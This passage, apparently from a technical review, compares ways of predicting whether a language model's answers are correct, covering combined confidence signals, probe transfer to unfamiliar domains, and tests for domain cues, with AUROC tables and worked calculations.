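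RACE needs no labels and doesn't use a probe or stated confidence. Wang and colleagues tested it with seven reasoning models on four question-answering datasets, using another language model as the grader. RACE had a higher AUROC than every published baseline in 27 of 28 cases, by 0.03 on average. The exception was QwQ-32B on SQuAD, where semantic entropy scored 0.80 and RACE scored 0.77.

About half of this gain seems to come from a better single signal. Wang and colleagues report each component's AUROC on HotpotQA for five models. The combination beat its best component by 0.017 on average, and for one model, contradiction between chains alone did as well as the combination. Tuning the weights on a fifth of each dataset added between 0.004 and 0.045 in four tests. The best weights differed between datasets, so a developer would have to tune them again for each new use.

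### What a typical gain is worth and what it costs

The average gains depend on the baseline as much as on the signals.

| Study | Signals combined | Baseline | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauhan and colleagues, best combiner | Consistency, token probability, stated confidence, P(True) | Best single scorer per setting | +0.031 |
| Chauhan and colleagues, logistic regression | Same | Same | +0.018 |
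| Phillips and colleagues | Probe, semantic entropy | Probe alone | +0.031 |
| Phillips and colleagues | Same | Semantic entropy alone | −0.005 |
| Wang and colleagues | Consistency of answers and of reasoning | Best published method per case | +0.030 |
| Wang and colleagues, HotpotQA | Same | RACE's best component | +0.017 |
| Ji and colleagues | Hedging, semantic entropy | Better of the two | +0.018 |
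| Gabriel and Wang | First-token probabilities, consistency | First-token score alone | +0.021 |

An increase of 0.03 in AUROC means the predictor correctly ranks three more of every 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong, and the threshold lets through 80% of the correct answers. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, raising AUROC from 0.788 to 0.819 cuts the number of wrong answers that get through from about 116 to about 98. This is a useful improvement, but a reasonably good single signal provides most of the protection against wrong answers.

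Sampling accounts for most of the computation. For short answers, the full ensemble needs ten extra generations, two short replies for stated confidence and P(True), and up to 55 comparisons between pairs of answers for each measure that groups them by meaning. For long answers, it needs ten sampled paragraphs and 21 calls to a second model to split and merge claims. It must also check every claim against every sample, which takes 320 checks for 32 claims, and more if the samples contain additional claims.

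Combining scorers adds much less computation if the system already samples, as many of the best single scorers require. Sampling also increases response time less than it increases computation, because a server can generate samples in parallel. For an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, Wang and colleagues measured 31 seconds for one answer and 46 seconds for an answer with five samples and a RACE score.

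Bera and colleagues found that most of their 30 generations were unnecessary. Five generations and four features gave an AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.789 for all 31 features in the same test.

Researchers have tested fewer combinations that need no sampling. Chauhan and colleagues did not test the combination of token probabilities, stated confidence and P(True) without samples. For open models, Phillips and colleagues combined the correctness probe with a semantic entropy probe, both of which can run on the prompt before the model writes anything. This pair averaged 0.82 on TriviaQA, 0.73 on BioASQ and 0.66 on MedicalQA, compared with 0.83, 0.76 and 0.70 for semantic entropy from ten samples.

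## What happens on unfamiliar domains

Developers rarely have labelled answers for every kind of question a predictor will face. A combiner fitted on trivia and school mathematics may later have to score answers about contracts or drug doses. Chauhan and colleagues found that most of the gain from combining output signals remains on a companion dataset in the same field, but they did not test transfer between fields. In studies that did, probes lost much of their accuracy and often did worse than sampling consistency, which needs no training.

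### The leave-one-domain-out test

A fair test imitates a developer who has no labels for the new domain.

1. Collect labelled answers from one language model in several domains, such as trivia, arithmetic, medicine and law.
2. Set one domain aside and fit everything on the others. This includes the probe, the choice of layer, the combiner, and the means and standard deviations that put the signals on a common scale.
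3. Freeze all of these and score the answers in the domain that was left out.
4. Compute AUROC within that domain, for the combination and for each signal alone.
5. Repeat with each domain left out in turn, and report every result as well as the average.

On a domain left out of training, the combination has to beat sampling consistency and stated confidence, both used without training, and the probe trained on other domains. Comparing the combination with an equal-weight average of the signals also shows whether the fitted weights helped. To measure how much accuracy the probe lost in transfer, it can be compared with a probe trained on the left-out domain.

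Beating the transferred probe is the weakest of these results, because a combination can do so just by containing consistency. Suppose that two signals have normally distributed scores with equal spread and make independent errors. If their AUROC values are A₁ and A₂, a sum with weights w₁ and w₂ has an AUROC of

Φ((w₁z₁ + w₂z₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²)), where z = Φ⁻¹(A)

The best weights are proportional to z₁ and z₂. A combiner fitted on the source domain learns the best weights for that domain and uses the same weights on unfamiliar domains.

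| Score | AUROC on the source domain | AUROC on the target domain |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Consistency | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Both, with the best weights for the source | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Both, with the best weights for the target | 0.83 | 0.68 |

On the target domain, the source-fitted combination scores 0.09 higher than the probe but slightly lower than consistency alone. Even with the best possible weights, the combination would score only 0.01 higher than consistency, and finding those weights would require labeled examples from the target domain. The target values for the two single signals are invented but realistic. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, measured 0.58 for a transferred probe and 0.67 for semantic entropy on Llama-3.1-8B.

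### How far correctness probes travel

Hadas Orgad and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes transfer between tasks that need similar skills but fail between different families of tasks. Such failures are hard to interpret because moving a probe to another dataset simultaneously changes the topic, the writing style and the way the wrong answers were written. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* changes these factors one at a time. The researchers took 500 medical licensing questions from MedQA and paired each with its correct answer and one wrong option. They had a language model rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's wording, a clinical note and casual internet language. For each of four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they then trained probes on the textbook versions.

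| What changed between training and testing | Average loss of AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Dataset: medical subjects of the MMLU exam | 0.12 |
| Dataset: MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams | 0.21 |

For the specialty test, the researchers trained on 7 of 15 specialties and tested on the other 8, repeating this with five random splits. The small loss suggests that a new topic alone does little harm. They also rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions in the style of MedQA, but this did not explain the large loss on MedMCQA, so question format is not the cause.

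The losses from changing the writing style and changing the dataset are not fully comparable. For each writing style, the researchers reported the layer that scored best on that style's test questions, but for the other datasets they kept the layer chosen on MedQA, as a deployed predictor would. If they had also kept the layer fixed across writing styles, that loss might have been larger. Separately, the wrong answers were exam options, not the model's own mistakes.

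On MedQA, the probe's lead over sampling consistency was at most 0.11, so a loss of 0.21 on MedMCQA would put the probe behind if consistency worked equally well on both datasets. The consistency baseline was also weak, because it used only three samples per question and its score could therefore take only four values.

Larger changes of task cause larger losses in performance. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested a detector built on individual neurons in the model's feed-forward layers instead of whole hidden states. Earlier work had found that fewer than 0.1% of these neurons predict errors on trivia. The detector multiplies each neuron's activation by the size of its output weights, then selects a small set of neurons using logistic regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero.

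Vaddi and Vaddi trained one classifier for each of six domains and tested each one on all six, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The domains were trivia, legal holdings, the sentiment of financial news, school science, moral judgements and vulnerabilities in code. Average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains (95% interval 0.545 to 0.581), so the transferred classifiers were only slightly better than chance.

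The six tasks differ in answer format as well as subject, and "hallucination" here means any wrong answer, including a wrong sentiment label. The result therefore measures transfer between very different tasks rather than between fields of knowledge. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains involve different neurons. Some of that difference could come from unstable neuron selection, because classifiers trained on the same domain with different random seeds shared only about 47% of their combined neurons. The aggregate comparison includes no untrained score, so it does not show whether sampling consistency would have done better on the same questions.

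### Semantic entropy probes and correctness probes

A probe trained to predict semantic entropy might lose less performance on unfamiliar domains, because models may represent uncertainty more consistently across domains than correctness. *Semantic Entropy Probes* reported in 2024 that such probes generalized better to new datasets than probes trained on correctness. They are also easier to train on many domains because they need no correctness labels.

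Deng and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They used six datasets: TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA, the reading-comprehension sets Belebele and CoQA, and the mathematics sets MATH and SVAMP. They trained each detector on one dataset and tested it on the other five, which is harder than training on five and testing on one. The table gives AUROC averaged over the six choices of training set.

| Detector | Trained? | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
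|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | No | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Yes | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Correctness probe | Yes | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy, from samples | No | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The correctness probe beat the semantic entropy probe in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and training set. Both were weak, though, and semantic entropy computed from sampled answers beat the correctness probe in 22 of the 24. The 2024 comparison used question-answering datasets, whereas the one by Deng and colleagues includes transfer between reading comprehension and mathematics. Semantic entropy probes may still do better than correctness probes when the new domain is closer to the training domain.

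The training set mattered as much as the type of probe. Correctness probes trained on CoQA scored 0.63 to 0.65 on the other five datasets, while those trained on Belebele scored 0.49 to 0.51. For Llama-3.2-3B, the probe trained on CoQA beat semantic entropy, 0.647 to 0.613. A developer cannot tell from accuracy on the source domain alone whether a probe will work on other domains.

The way Deng and colleagues aggregated the test sets adds some uncertainty. They describe the test data as an equal mixture of the five datasets and treat the AUROC on that mixture as equivalent to the average of the five separate AUROCs. The two can differ, because a pooled AUROC also rises when a score separates easy datasets from hard ones, as in the BEACON results.

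In a separate test, Deng and colleagues trained only on CoQA and scored answers from a system that retrieves documents before answering. Semantic entropy beat the correctness probe in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets, by 0.03 on average. The retrieved documents did not change the ranking of the two signals.

### Instability over a conversation

Deng and colleagues designed SpikeScore, a probe-based score that depends less on the training domain. It combines activations with a form of consistency measured over successive turns of one conversation instead of over independent samples.

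After the model answers, an automatic script asks follow-up questions until the conversation contains 20 answers. A correctness probe, trained on one dataset, gives each answer a score S between 0 and 1. SpikeScore is the sharpest bend in that sequence:

SpikeScore = max |Sₖ₊₁ − 2Sₖ + Sₖ₋₁|

If three successive scores are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, their absolute second difference is |0.3 − 1.8 + 0.2| = 1.3. For 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, it is 0.2. A large value means the probe's score rose and fell abruptly, which Deng and colleagues observed more often when the first answer was wrong. In their examples, the model kept reversing its position after a wrong first answer but made only small corrections after a right one. If a new domain shifts all the probe's scores up or down by the same amount, the second difference doesn't change.

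SpikeScore averaged 0.75 to 0.79 across the four models, compared with 0.62 to 0.67 for semantic entropy on the same test sets. It beat ICR Probe, another trained detector, by only about 0.04 on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, 0.01 on Qwen3-8B, and almost nothing on Llama-3.2-3B.

Most of the gain over an ordinary probe comes from the conversation. Deng and colleagues replaced the correctness probe with other scores and applied the same formula. The figures below are averages over the four models.

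| Score given to each turn | Used alone on the first answer | Used in SpikeScore |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the answer's tokens are; untrained) | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Correctness probe | 0.57 | 0.77 |

With this method, two probes that had been close to useless on the new domains became better than any untrained version, the best of which reached 0.73. A probe can therefore provide useful information on an unfamiliar domain even when its scores for single answers rank those answers poorly. The method needs 19 further answers, about twice as many as semantic entropy with ten samples, and a server cannot generate them in parallel because each depends on the one before.

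Deng and colleagues also give a theoretical guarantee that a wrong answer has a higher SpikeScore than a right one with probability at least 0.775. It relies on their observations that wrong answers average more than 2μ, where μ is the average score of right answers, that the standard deviation for right answers is at most 0.2μ, and that the standard deviation for wrong answers is at most 2.5 times as large. The difference between a wrong and a right answer's scores then averages more than μ, with a variance of at most (1 + 2.5²) × (0.2μ)² = 0.29μ². Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, gives the bound of 1 / (1 + 0.29) = 0.775.

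This probability is the AUROC, so all six results for Llama-3.1-8B, the model on which the researchers measured these conditions, should be at least 0.775. Three are lower (0.745, 0.765 and 0.772). Either the conditions do not hold exactly for those test sets, or the researchers computed the two sets of figures differently. The guarantee applies to a new domain only if the three conditions hold there, which a developer cannot check without labels.

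### Scores with little or no fitting

A detector with only one or two fitted settings has fewer parameters that could be wrong for a new domain than a probe with thousands of weights. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) tested such detectors on HaluBench, a benchmark assembled from six sources. Each example contains a passage, a question and an existing answer, and is labeled by whether the passage supports the answer. An answer can be true without support from the passage, so these labels don't measure correctness in general.

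Qwen3-8B read each example, and the detectors computed their scores from its attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. One detector, RAUQ, requires no fitting. The others use about 150 labelled examples per source to select a layer, a number of attention heads or particular heads. Unlike the other studies in this section, this one includes a true leave-one-out test, in which these detectors were tuned on five sources and tested on the sixth.

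| Detector | RAGTruth | CovidQA | PubMedQA | FinanceBench | DROP | HaluEval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ (no fitting) | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| INTRYGUE | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Sink rate (one term of INTRYGUE) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| LLM-Check | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
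| TOHA | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Lookback Lens (simplified) | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

On average, the best fitted detectors perform as well as the unfitted one. Fitting on more sources helped little, which Volodichev and colleagues attribute to each detector still picking only one setting.

INTRYGUE adjusts an entropy score according to the behaviour of induction heads, which are attention heads that look back at earlier parts of the input. The INTRYGUE paper describes the detector as one that transfers, because its average AUROC fell by at most 0.01 between the source used for fitting and the other five. But its AUROC ranges from 0.41 on DROP, a reading-comprehension set, to 0.92 on HaluEval. On DROP, it scored between 0.38 and 0.41 whichever source the researchers used for fitting. The paper's explanation is that a score that indicates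 an unsupported answer elsewhere indicates a supported one on DROP. Fitting on DROP itself did not help, because the procedure chooses the number of heads and cannot change the sign of the score.

The evidence for the reversal is only suggestive. Each source has just 138 to 166 test examples, and the 95% interval typically extends about 0.09 on either side, so a score of 0.41 is at the edge of chance. The similar results from all the fitting sources add little confirmation because they come from the same DROP examples.

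A reversed signal harms a combination more than an uninformative signal does. Suppose a combiner gives equal weight to RAUQ, which has an AUROC of 0.66 on DROP, and to another score with independent errors. By the formula above, the combination's AUROC is 0.61 if the other score is pure noise and 0.55 if the other score's AUROC is 0.41. A combiner fitted on RAGTruth and HaluEval, where INTRYGUE is the better detector, would give INTRYGUE more weight than RAUQ and do even worse on DROP.

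The detectors succeed on different sources, so combining them could help in principle. Picking the better of RAUQ and INTRYGUE for each source would give an average of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for INTRYGUE alone. But that choice requires labels from the new source, and no detector was useful on FinanceBench, where none exceeded 0.53.

### Merged features across languages and datasets

The transfer results so far, except SpikeScore's, are for single signals. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) tested a detector that combines three groups of features on six open models that handle both Arabic and English and have up to 14 billion parameters. The detector used neither sampling consistency nor stated confidence.

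- The hidden-state group measures how much the model's internal representation changes from one selected layer to the next, averaged over the tokens of the answer. It does not contain the activations that an ordinary probe reads.
- The attention group applies the same two measures of change to the attention weights.
- The token-probability group summarizes the model's probabilities over the answer, for example the lowest probability of any top-ranked token.

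A small neural network takes all three groups as input and predicts whether the answer is wrong. The researchers trained and tested it on TruthfulQA in English, on an Arabic translation of 772 of its questions, and on HalluScore, a separate set of 827 Arabic questions that also covers Arabic culture, religion and mathematical reasoning. The table shows AUROC averaged over the six models.

| Trained on | Tested on | Transferred detector | Detector trained on the test domain |
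|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, English | TruthfulQA, Arabic | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| TruthfulQA, Arabic | TruthfulQA, English | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| TruthfulQA, Arabic | HalluScore | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| HalluScore | TruthfulQA, Arabic | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| TruthfulQA, English | HalluScore | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| HalluScore | TruthfulQA, English | 0.59 | 0.72 |

Transfer lowered the average in five of the six directions. The exception was training on Arabic TruthfulQA and testing on HalluScore, where four of the six models scored higher than they did with a detector trained on HalluScore itself. Phi-4-mini rose from 0.57 to 0.72 and Aya from 0.80 to 0.86. Alansari and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA gives cleaner training examples than HalluScore, which is more ambiguous.

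These rises were measured on test sets with very few correct answers. For Phi-4-mini, the detector trained and tested on HalluScore had an F1 of 97.77% in all six training runs. A detector that calls every answer wrong would get the same F1 if 197 of the 206 test answers were wrong, which leaves 9 correct ones. The same arithmetic gives 12 correct answers for Aya. With 9 correct answers, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.08, so a rise of 0.15 is weak evidence. The paper reports little variation between training runs, but that does not capture this uncertainty because every run uses the same test answers.

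Some models' scores fell below chance. Silma dropped to 0.43 in the transfer from English to Arabic and to 0.44 in the other direction, and ALLaM dropped to 0.44 in the transfer from HalluScore to Arabic TruthfulQA. The researchers also retrained the detector on each feature group and each pair of groups, which shows what went wrong for Silma.

| Features | Silma, English to Arabic | Silma, Arabic to English |
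|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Attention | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Attention and token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| All three | 0.43 | 0.44 |

In the English-to-Arabic test, adding the hidden-state features to the other two groups lowered the score from 0.75 to 0.43. The hidden-state features ranked answers in the wrong order, and the network gave them enough weight to override the other groups. ALLaM's failure was different because no group or pair of groups scored above 0.50.

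Alansari and colleagues call the full set of features the most reliable choice. The table below compares it with the best single group of features for each combination of model and datasets. This baseline is hard to beat because the best group is chosen using the test results.

| Test | Full set better than the best single group | Average difference in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 12 of 18 | +0.014 |
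| Other dataset, same language | 9 of 12 | +0.009 |
| Other dataset and language | 7 of 12 | −0.002 |
| Other language, same questions | 7 of 12 | −0.025 |

After a transfer, the merged detector still won more often than it lost, but its losses were larger than its gains. The average across languages is negative only because of Silma's two failures, and would be +0.018 without them. Someone choosing a detector in advance has to weigh a small likely gain against an occasional collapse that can't be noticed without labels from the new domain.

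The paper's conclusion that hidden-state features are the most transferable holds between the two Arabic datasets but not across languages. Across languages, attention features alone beat hidden-state features alone by about 0.055 on average, and dropping the hidden-state features from the full set raised the average by 0.032.

Alansari and colleagues also shuffled each feature group's values among the test answers to see how much the trained detector relied on that group. AUROC falls if the group helped and rises if it hurt. Within a dataset and between the Arabic datasets, the detector relied overwhelmingly on hidden states. Across languages, shuffling any one group had only a small effect on average, but the average can hide cases like Silma's, which the retraining results show more clearly.

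The cross-language results may also be better than a developer would get, because the researchers rescaled the test features using the distribution of the whole test set. This needs no labels, but it needs a batch of answers from the new domain, which breaks the rule that every fitted value comes from the source. GPT-4o labeled the answers and counted "I don't know" as correct. Its labels agreed with a human annotator's on 91% of the 180 answers checked.

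### All three signals on an unseen domain

None of the studies discussed here trains a predictor that combines a probe, sampling consistency and stated confidence, and then tests it on an unseen domain. Such a study may exist elsewhere.

| Study | Signals | Unfamiliar domain? | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | All three, separately | Yes | A combination of the three |
| Alansari and colleagues | Hidden states, attention, token probabilities, merged | Yes | Consistency, stated confidence, an untrained baseline |
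| Volodichev and colleagues | Attention scores, separately | Yes | The three signals, and a combination fitted on some sources and tested on another |
| Phillips and colleagues | Probe and semantic entropy, merged | No | Stated confidence and transfer |
| Chauhan and colleagues | Consistency, token probabilities, stated confidence, P(True), merged | Companion datasets only | A probe and distant domains |

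A rough estimate from the single-signal results suggests that combining the signals would gain little. Averaged over the four models that Deng and colleagues tested, the transferred probe scored 0.57, semantic entropy 0.65 and stated confidence 0.52. If the three made independent errors and a developer knew the best weights, the combination would score 0.66 under the formula for normally distributed scores, less than 0.02 above semantic entropy alone. If the probe and semantic entropy had a correlation of 0.5 among answers with the same label, the probe would add nothing. Phillips and colleagues found correlations of roughly this size on TriviaQA.

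This estimate is probably too high for a combiner whose weights come from the source domain, and too low if the probe helps on particular kinds of answer. A probe might be useless on average and still detect self-consistent errors, which semantic entropy cannot, and the average AUROC of each signal would not show this. SpikeScore is also a reason for caution about dismissing a weak probe, because it reached 0.77 by applying a probe that scored 0.57 alone to a whole conversation.

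The CrossHallu results cover part of the missing experiment. They show that a learned combination can fall below chance when one of its inputs reverses direction, even though its other inputs still work. They don't show how often this would happen if consistency were one of the inputs. Agreement among samples rarely makes an answer less likely to be right, whereas a high value of a hidden-state feature can indicate either a right or a wrong answer.

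## Testing whether the combination has learned domain cues

A predictor that ranks answers well in one domain and barely beats chance in the next has probably learned domain cues. A domain cue is a feature that predicts correctness in the source domain only because of that domain's mix of questions. Suppose a training set mixes trivia, which the model usually gets right, with mathematics, which it usually gets wrong. A predictor can reach a high AUROC on that set by scoring every trivia answer above every mathematics answer, without telling right trivia answers from wrong ones. Learning to separate trivia from mathematics would not help it predict which answers about contracts are correct.

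Sampling consistency and stated confidence can carry domain cues even though they need no training. Both vary with a question's topic and difficulty, and the combiner learns from the source domain how much weight to give each.

### Common cues

The simplest cue is a dataset's accuracy rate. In *HalluScan*, models gave false answers to 2.5% of commonsense questions, 74% of open-domain questions and 93% of scientific ones. With equal numbers of questions from each domain, a predictor given only the domain would have an AUROC of 0.91.

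A question's topic can also act as a domain cue. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found that Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 47% of questions about events before its training cutoff, but only 20% of questions about later events. Simple features of the question text, mainly the year it mentions, identify the later questions with about 95% accuracy, so a probe trained on such data could learn to detect recent years. To break the link between recent years and wrong answers, Kazei added obscure questions about older events that the model often gets wrong, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars.

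Answer length is another cue. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that wrong answers tend to be longer and that length alone often detects them as well as more sophisticated methods do. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), one model's hallucination rate on one dataset rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of responses to 0.85 in the longest. The uncertainty scores tested there did not consistently depend on length, so a dataset can contain a cue that not all signals depend on.

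Gabriel and Wang tested whether their first-token score depends on answer length by removing the effect of correctness from both and correlating what was left. On PopQA the correlation shrank to between −0.02 and −0.04. On TriviaQA it was still −0.17 and −0.18 for two of the three models, so the score partly tracks length there.

Difficulty is harder to classify, because recognising hard questions is useful. Whether this ability transfers to other domains depends on how the predictor recognises them. The number of steps in a logic proof may predict errors on logic puzzles, but it can't help predict errors on questions about drug doses.

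### How three signals can share one cue

On hard questions, the probe's score, the agreement among samples and the model's stated confidence can all fall together. Combining them then gives a better measure of difficulty and a higher AUROC on the source domain.

For example, let each signal be the sum of a shared cue and its own independent noise, both with a standard deviation of 1 among answers with the same label. In the source domain, the cue is 1.5 higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones. Each signal alone has an AUROC of 0.77, and the average of the three has 0.82, because averaging cancels some of the noise. If the cue doesn't differ between right and wrong answers in the target domain, the individual signals and their average all have an AUROC of 0.50 there, so the 0.05 gain from averaging doesn't transfer.

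*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) offers a reason why probes and sampling might overlap this much. It proposes that the directions probes find before the model answers reflect how concentrated its possible answers are. The directions they find after it answers reflect how much probability the model gives that answer compared with other answers to the same question. If this is right, a probe is largely a faster way to estimate sampling consistency, and the two would share most of their cues.

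### A worked transfer example

A combination can also lose accuracy when only one of its signals relied on a cue. Suppose the three signals make independent errors, and each signal's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 among right answers and also among wrong ones. The separation d is the average score of right answers minus that of wrong ones. The difference between the scores of a random right answer and a random wrong one has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, so the signal's AUROC is Φ(d/√2).

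In the source domain, the separations are 1.5 for the probe, 1.0 for consistency and 0.3 for stated confidence. The best weight for each signal is its separation, and logistic regression approaches these weights as the number of labelled answers grows. The weighted sum differs between right and wrong answers by 1.5² + 1.0² + 0.3² = 3.34 on average, and its standard deviation is √3.34 = 1.83. The combined separation is therefore 3.34/1.83 = 1.83, which gives an AUROC of 0.90.

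Now suppose the probe relied entirely on a domain cue, so its separation in the target domain is 0, while the other two signals keep theirs. The mean weighted sums for correct and incorrect answers then differ by only 1.0² + 0.3² = 1.09. The standard deviation of the sum is still 1.83, because the probe's score varies as much as before and now adds only noise. The separation drops to 1.09/1.83 = 0.60 and the AUROC to 0.66.

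| Score | AUROC on the source domain | AUROC on the target domain |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Consistency | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| All three, with the best weights for the source | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| All three, with equal weights | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| All three, with the best weights for the target | 0.77 | 0.77 |

As in the earlier two-signal example, the combination beats the transferred probe (here by 0.16) but does worse than consistency alone (by 0.10). Equal weights do slightly worse than the fitted weights on the source domain but better on the target, because they rely less on the probe.

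To find how much the probe must keep for the combination to match consistency, let x be the probe's separation in the target domain and set the combined separation equal to 1.0:

(1.5x + 1.09) / 1.83 = 1.0, so x = 0.49

This is about a third of the original 1.5 and corresponds to a probe AUROC of 0.64. The break-even point is lower if consistency also weakens, and it falls to 0.58 with the averages that Deng and colleagues measured for semantic entropy and stated confidence on new domains. Their transferred correctness probes scored close to 0.58, so a combination with these source weights would have roughly matched semantic entropy.

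Correlation between the signals raises the break-even point. *Combining Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy in Detecting Diseases With Group‐Tested Data* gives Su and Liu's formula for combining medical test results, in which the best weights are the separations multiplied by the inverse of the signals' covariance matrix. If the probe and consistency have a correlation of 0.5 among answers with the same label, the weights for the probe, consistency and verbalized confidence change from 1.5, 1.0 and 0.3 to 1.33, 0.33 and 0.30. Consistency's weight falls the most because the probe, which is the stronger signal, already contains part of the same information.

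| | Independent signals | Probe and consistency correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Combination on the source domain | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Combination on the target domain, if the probe fails | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Consistency alone | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Probe AUROC needed to match consistency | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Correlation therefore reduces the gain over the probe alone to less than 0.01 on the source domain and increases the loss on the target domain.

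The following six tests help show how much a real combination depends on domain cues. The first three need only the source data, the fourth needs several graded answers per question, and the last two need labelled answers from a second domain, which can be one left out of training.

### A baseline that sees only the question text

The researcher trains a classifier on the words of the question, using the same folds and labels as the combination. It is usually logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which give a word more weight if it is frequent in the question and rare elsewhere. The classifier has no access to the model or its answer, so it can only learn which kinds of question the model gets wrong.

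If the baseline matches the combination, the combination's score on the source domain is not evidence that it detects errors. If the combination does much better, it uses information that is hard to extract from the words. The researcher should also add the combination's score to the baseline and measure the gain.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares probes on activations from before the answer with a TF-IDF baseline. It reports AUROC for two Qwen2.5-Math models using greedy decoding.

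| Dataset | Probe, 1.5B model | Question text, 1.5B model | Probe, 7B model | Question text, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.762 | 0.581 | 0.778 | 0.537 |
| MATH | 0.837 | 0.762 | 0.827 | 0.760 |
| AIME | 0.911 | 0.589 | 0.753 | 0.741 |

The probe's scores on MATH and GSM8K are similar, but the question text explains much more of the MATH score. MATH problems vary widely in difficulty, and prompt length alone reached about 0.70 there when the target was the majority answer of five samples. With that target, the text baseline beat the 7B model's probe on AIME, 0.840 to 0.765. Similarly, Ghosh and colleagues audited probes that predict sampling disagreement and found that a bag-of-words classifier matched early-layer probes on most factual question sets.

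Kazei compared each probe with the strongest of four text baselines, one of which also received the annotator's difficulty category. On Kazei's own 784 questions, the correctness probe for Qwen3-1.7B was at most 3 percentage points more accurate than the strongest baseline, a difference within the variation between folds. On PopQA, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the margin was 4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 6 for Qwen3-4B and 25 for Llama 3.2 3B.

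The Llama probe also transferred better. When Kazei moved probes between the three datasets without refitting, the Llama probe kept 81% of its margin over always guessing the majority label, whereas transfer collapsed for the Qwen and Gemma probes. This suggests that a large margin over question text is a good sign for transfer, but the evidence comes from three small models. Kazei attributes the difference to the models' post-training, which for Llama included teaching it to refuse questions it would confidently get wrong.

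Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that probes transfer. Their question-only probes, trained on trivia, predicted success on other knowledge datasets better than stated confidence did, and they conclude that the probes detect more than dataset-specific features. This is the main evidence against the view that probes mostly learn cues. However, knowledge datasets can share a cue, such as how famous the person or place in the question is, so the result doesn't show whether the probes would transfer to arithmetic or code.

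The wording of answers can also leak the label. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports that four of the six benchmarks it examined put a correct and a false answer in the same prompt. On one of them, HaluEval, a score based only on text similarity to the reference answer reached an AUROC of 0.98. The paper flags any detector whose AUROC is within 0.05 of the text score's AUROC. The text score uses the reference answer, which a deployed predictor doesn't have, so a classifier trained on the answers' words would be a fairer control.

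On HaluBench, probes on upper layers averaged about 0.88 across twelve models, while the text score was at chance. The probes detected something the text score did not, but it may have been the source of each question, since HaluBench mixes questions from several sources.

### A baseline that sees only the dataset's name

This baseline scores each answer by the model's accuracy on that answer's dataset in the training data. If a model is right 80% of the time on one dataset and 20% on another of the same size, the baseline has an AUROC of 0.80, although it cannot rank answers within a dataset.

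If the name-only baseline scores close to the combination, most of the combination's pooled performance could come from recognising the dataset. In the earlier estimate for BEACON, for example, dataset error rates alone gave about 0.78, against 0.81 for 31 features. Performance that comes from recognising the dataset cannot transfer to a new domain, because the training data contains no accuracy rate for that domain. If the baseline scores near 0.5, the datasets are about equally hard for the model and this cue is absent.

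*HalluPrism* (2026) ran this test on models that answer questions about images. A classifier given only the dataset's name predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.976. Adding a confidence score raised this to 0.986, and also adding the model's identity and scores for how it responds to altered inputs raised it to 0.991. The dataset's name is more informative here than it would be for predicting correctness alone, because the classifier also had to predict the type of failure and each dataset mostly tests one type. Macro-F1, which weights every failure type equally, rose more, from 0.558 to 0.783, so the extra signals helped distinguish the types.

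### AUROC within each dataset and over pooled data

Pooled AUROC also rises when a score separates easy datasets from hard ones. Within-dataset AUROC removes this effect by comparing only answers from the same dataset. Researchers should report the value for each dataset as well as the average.

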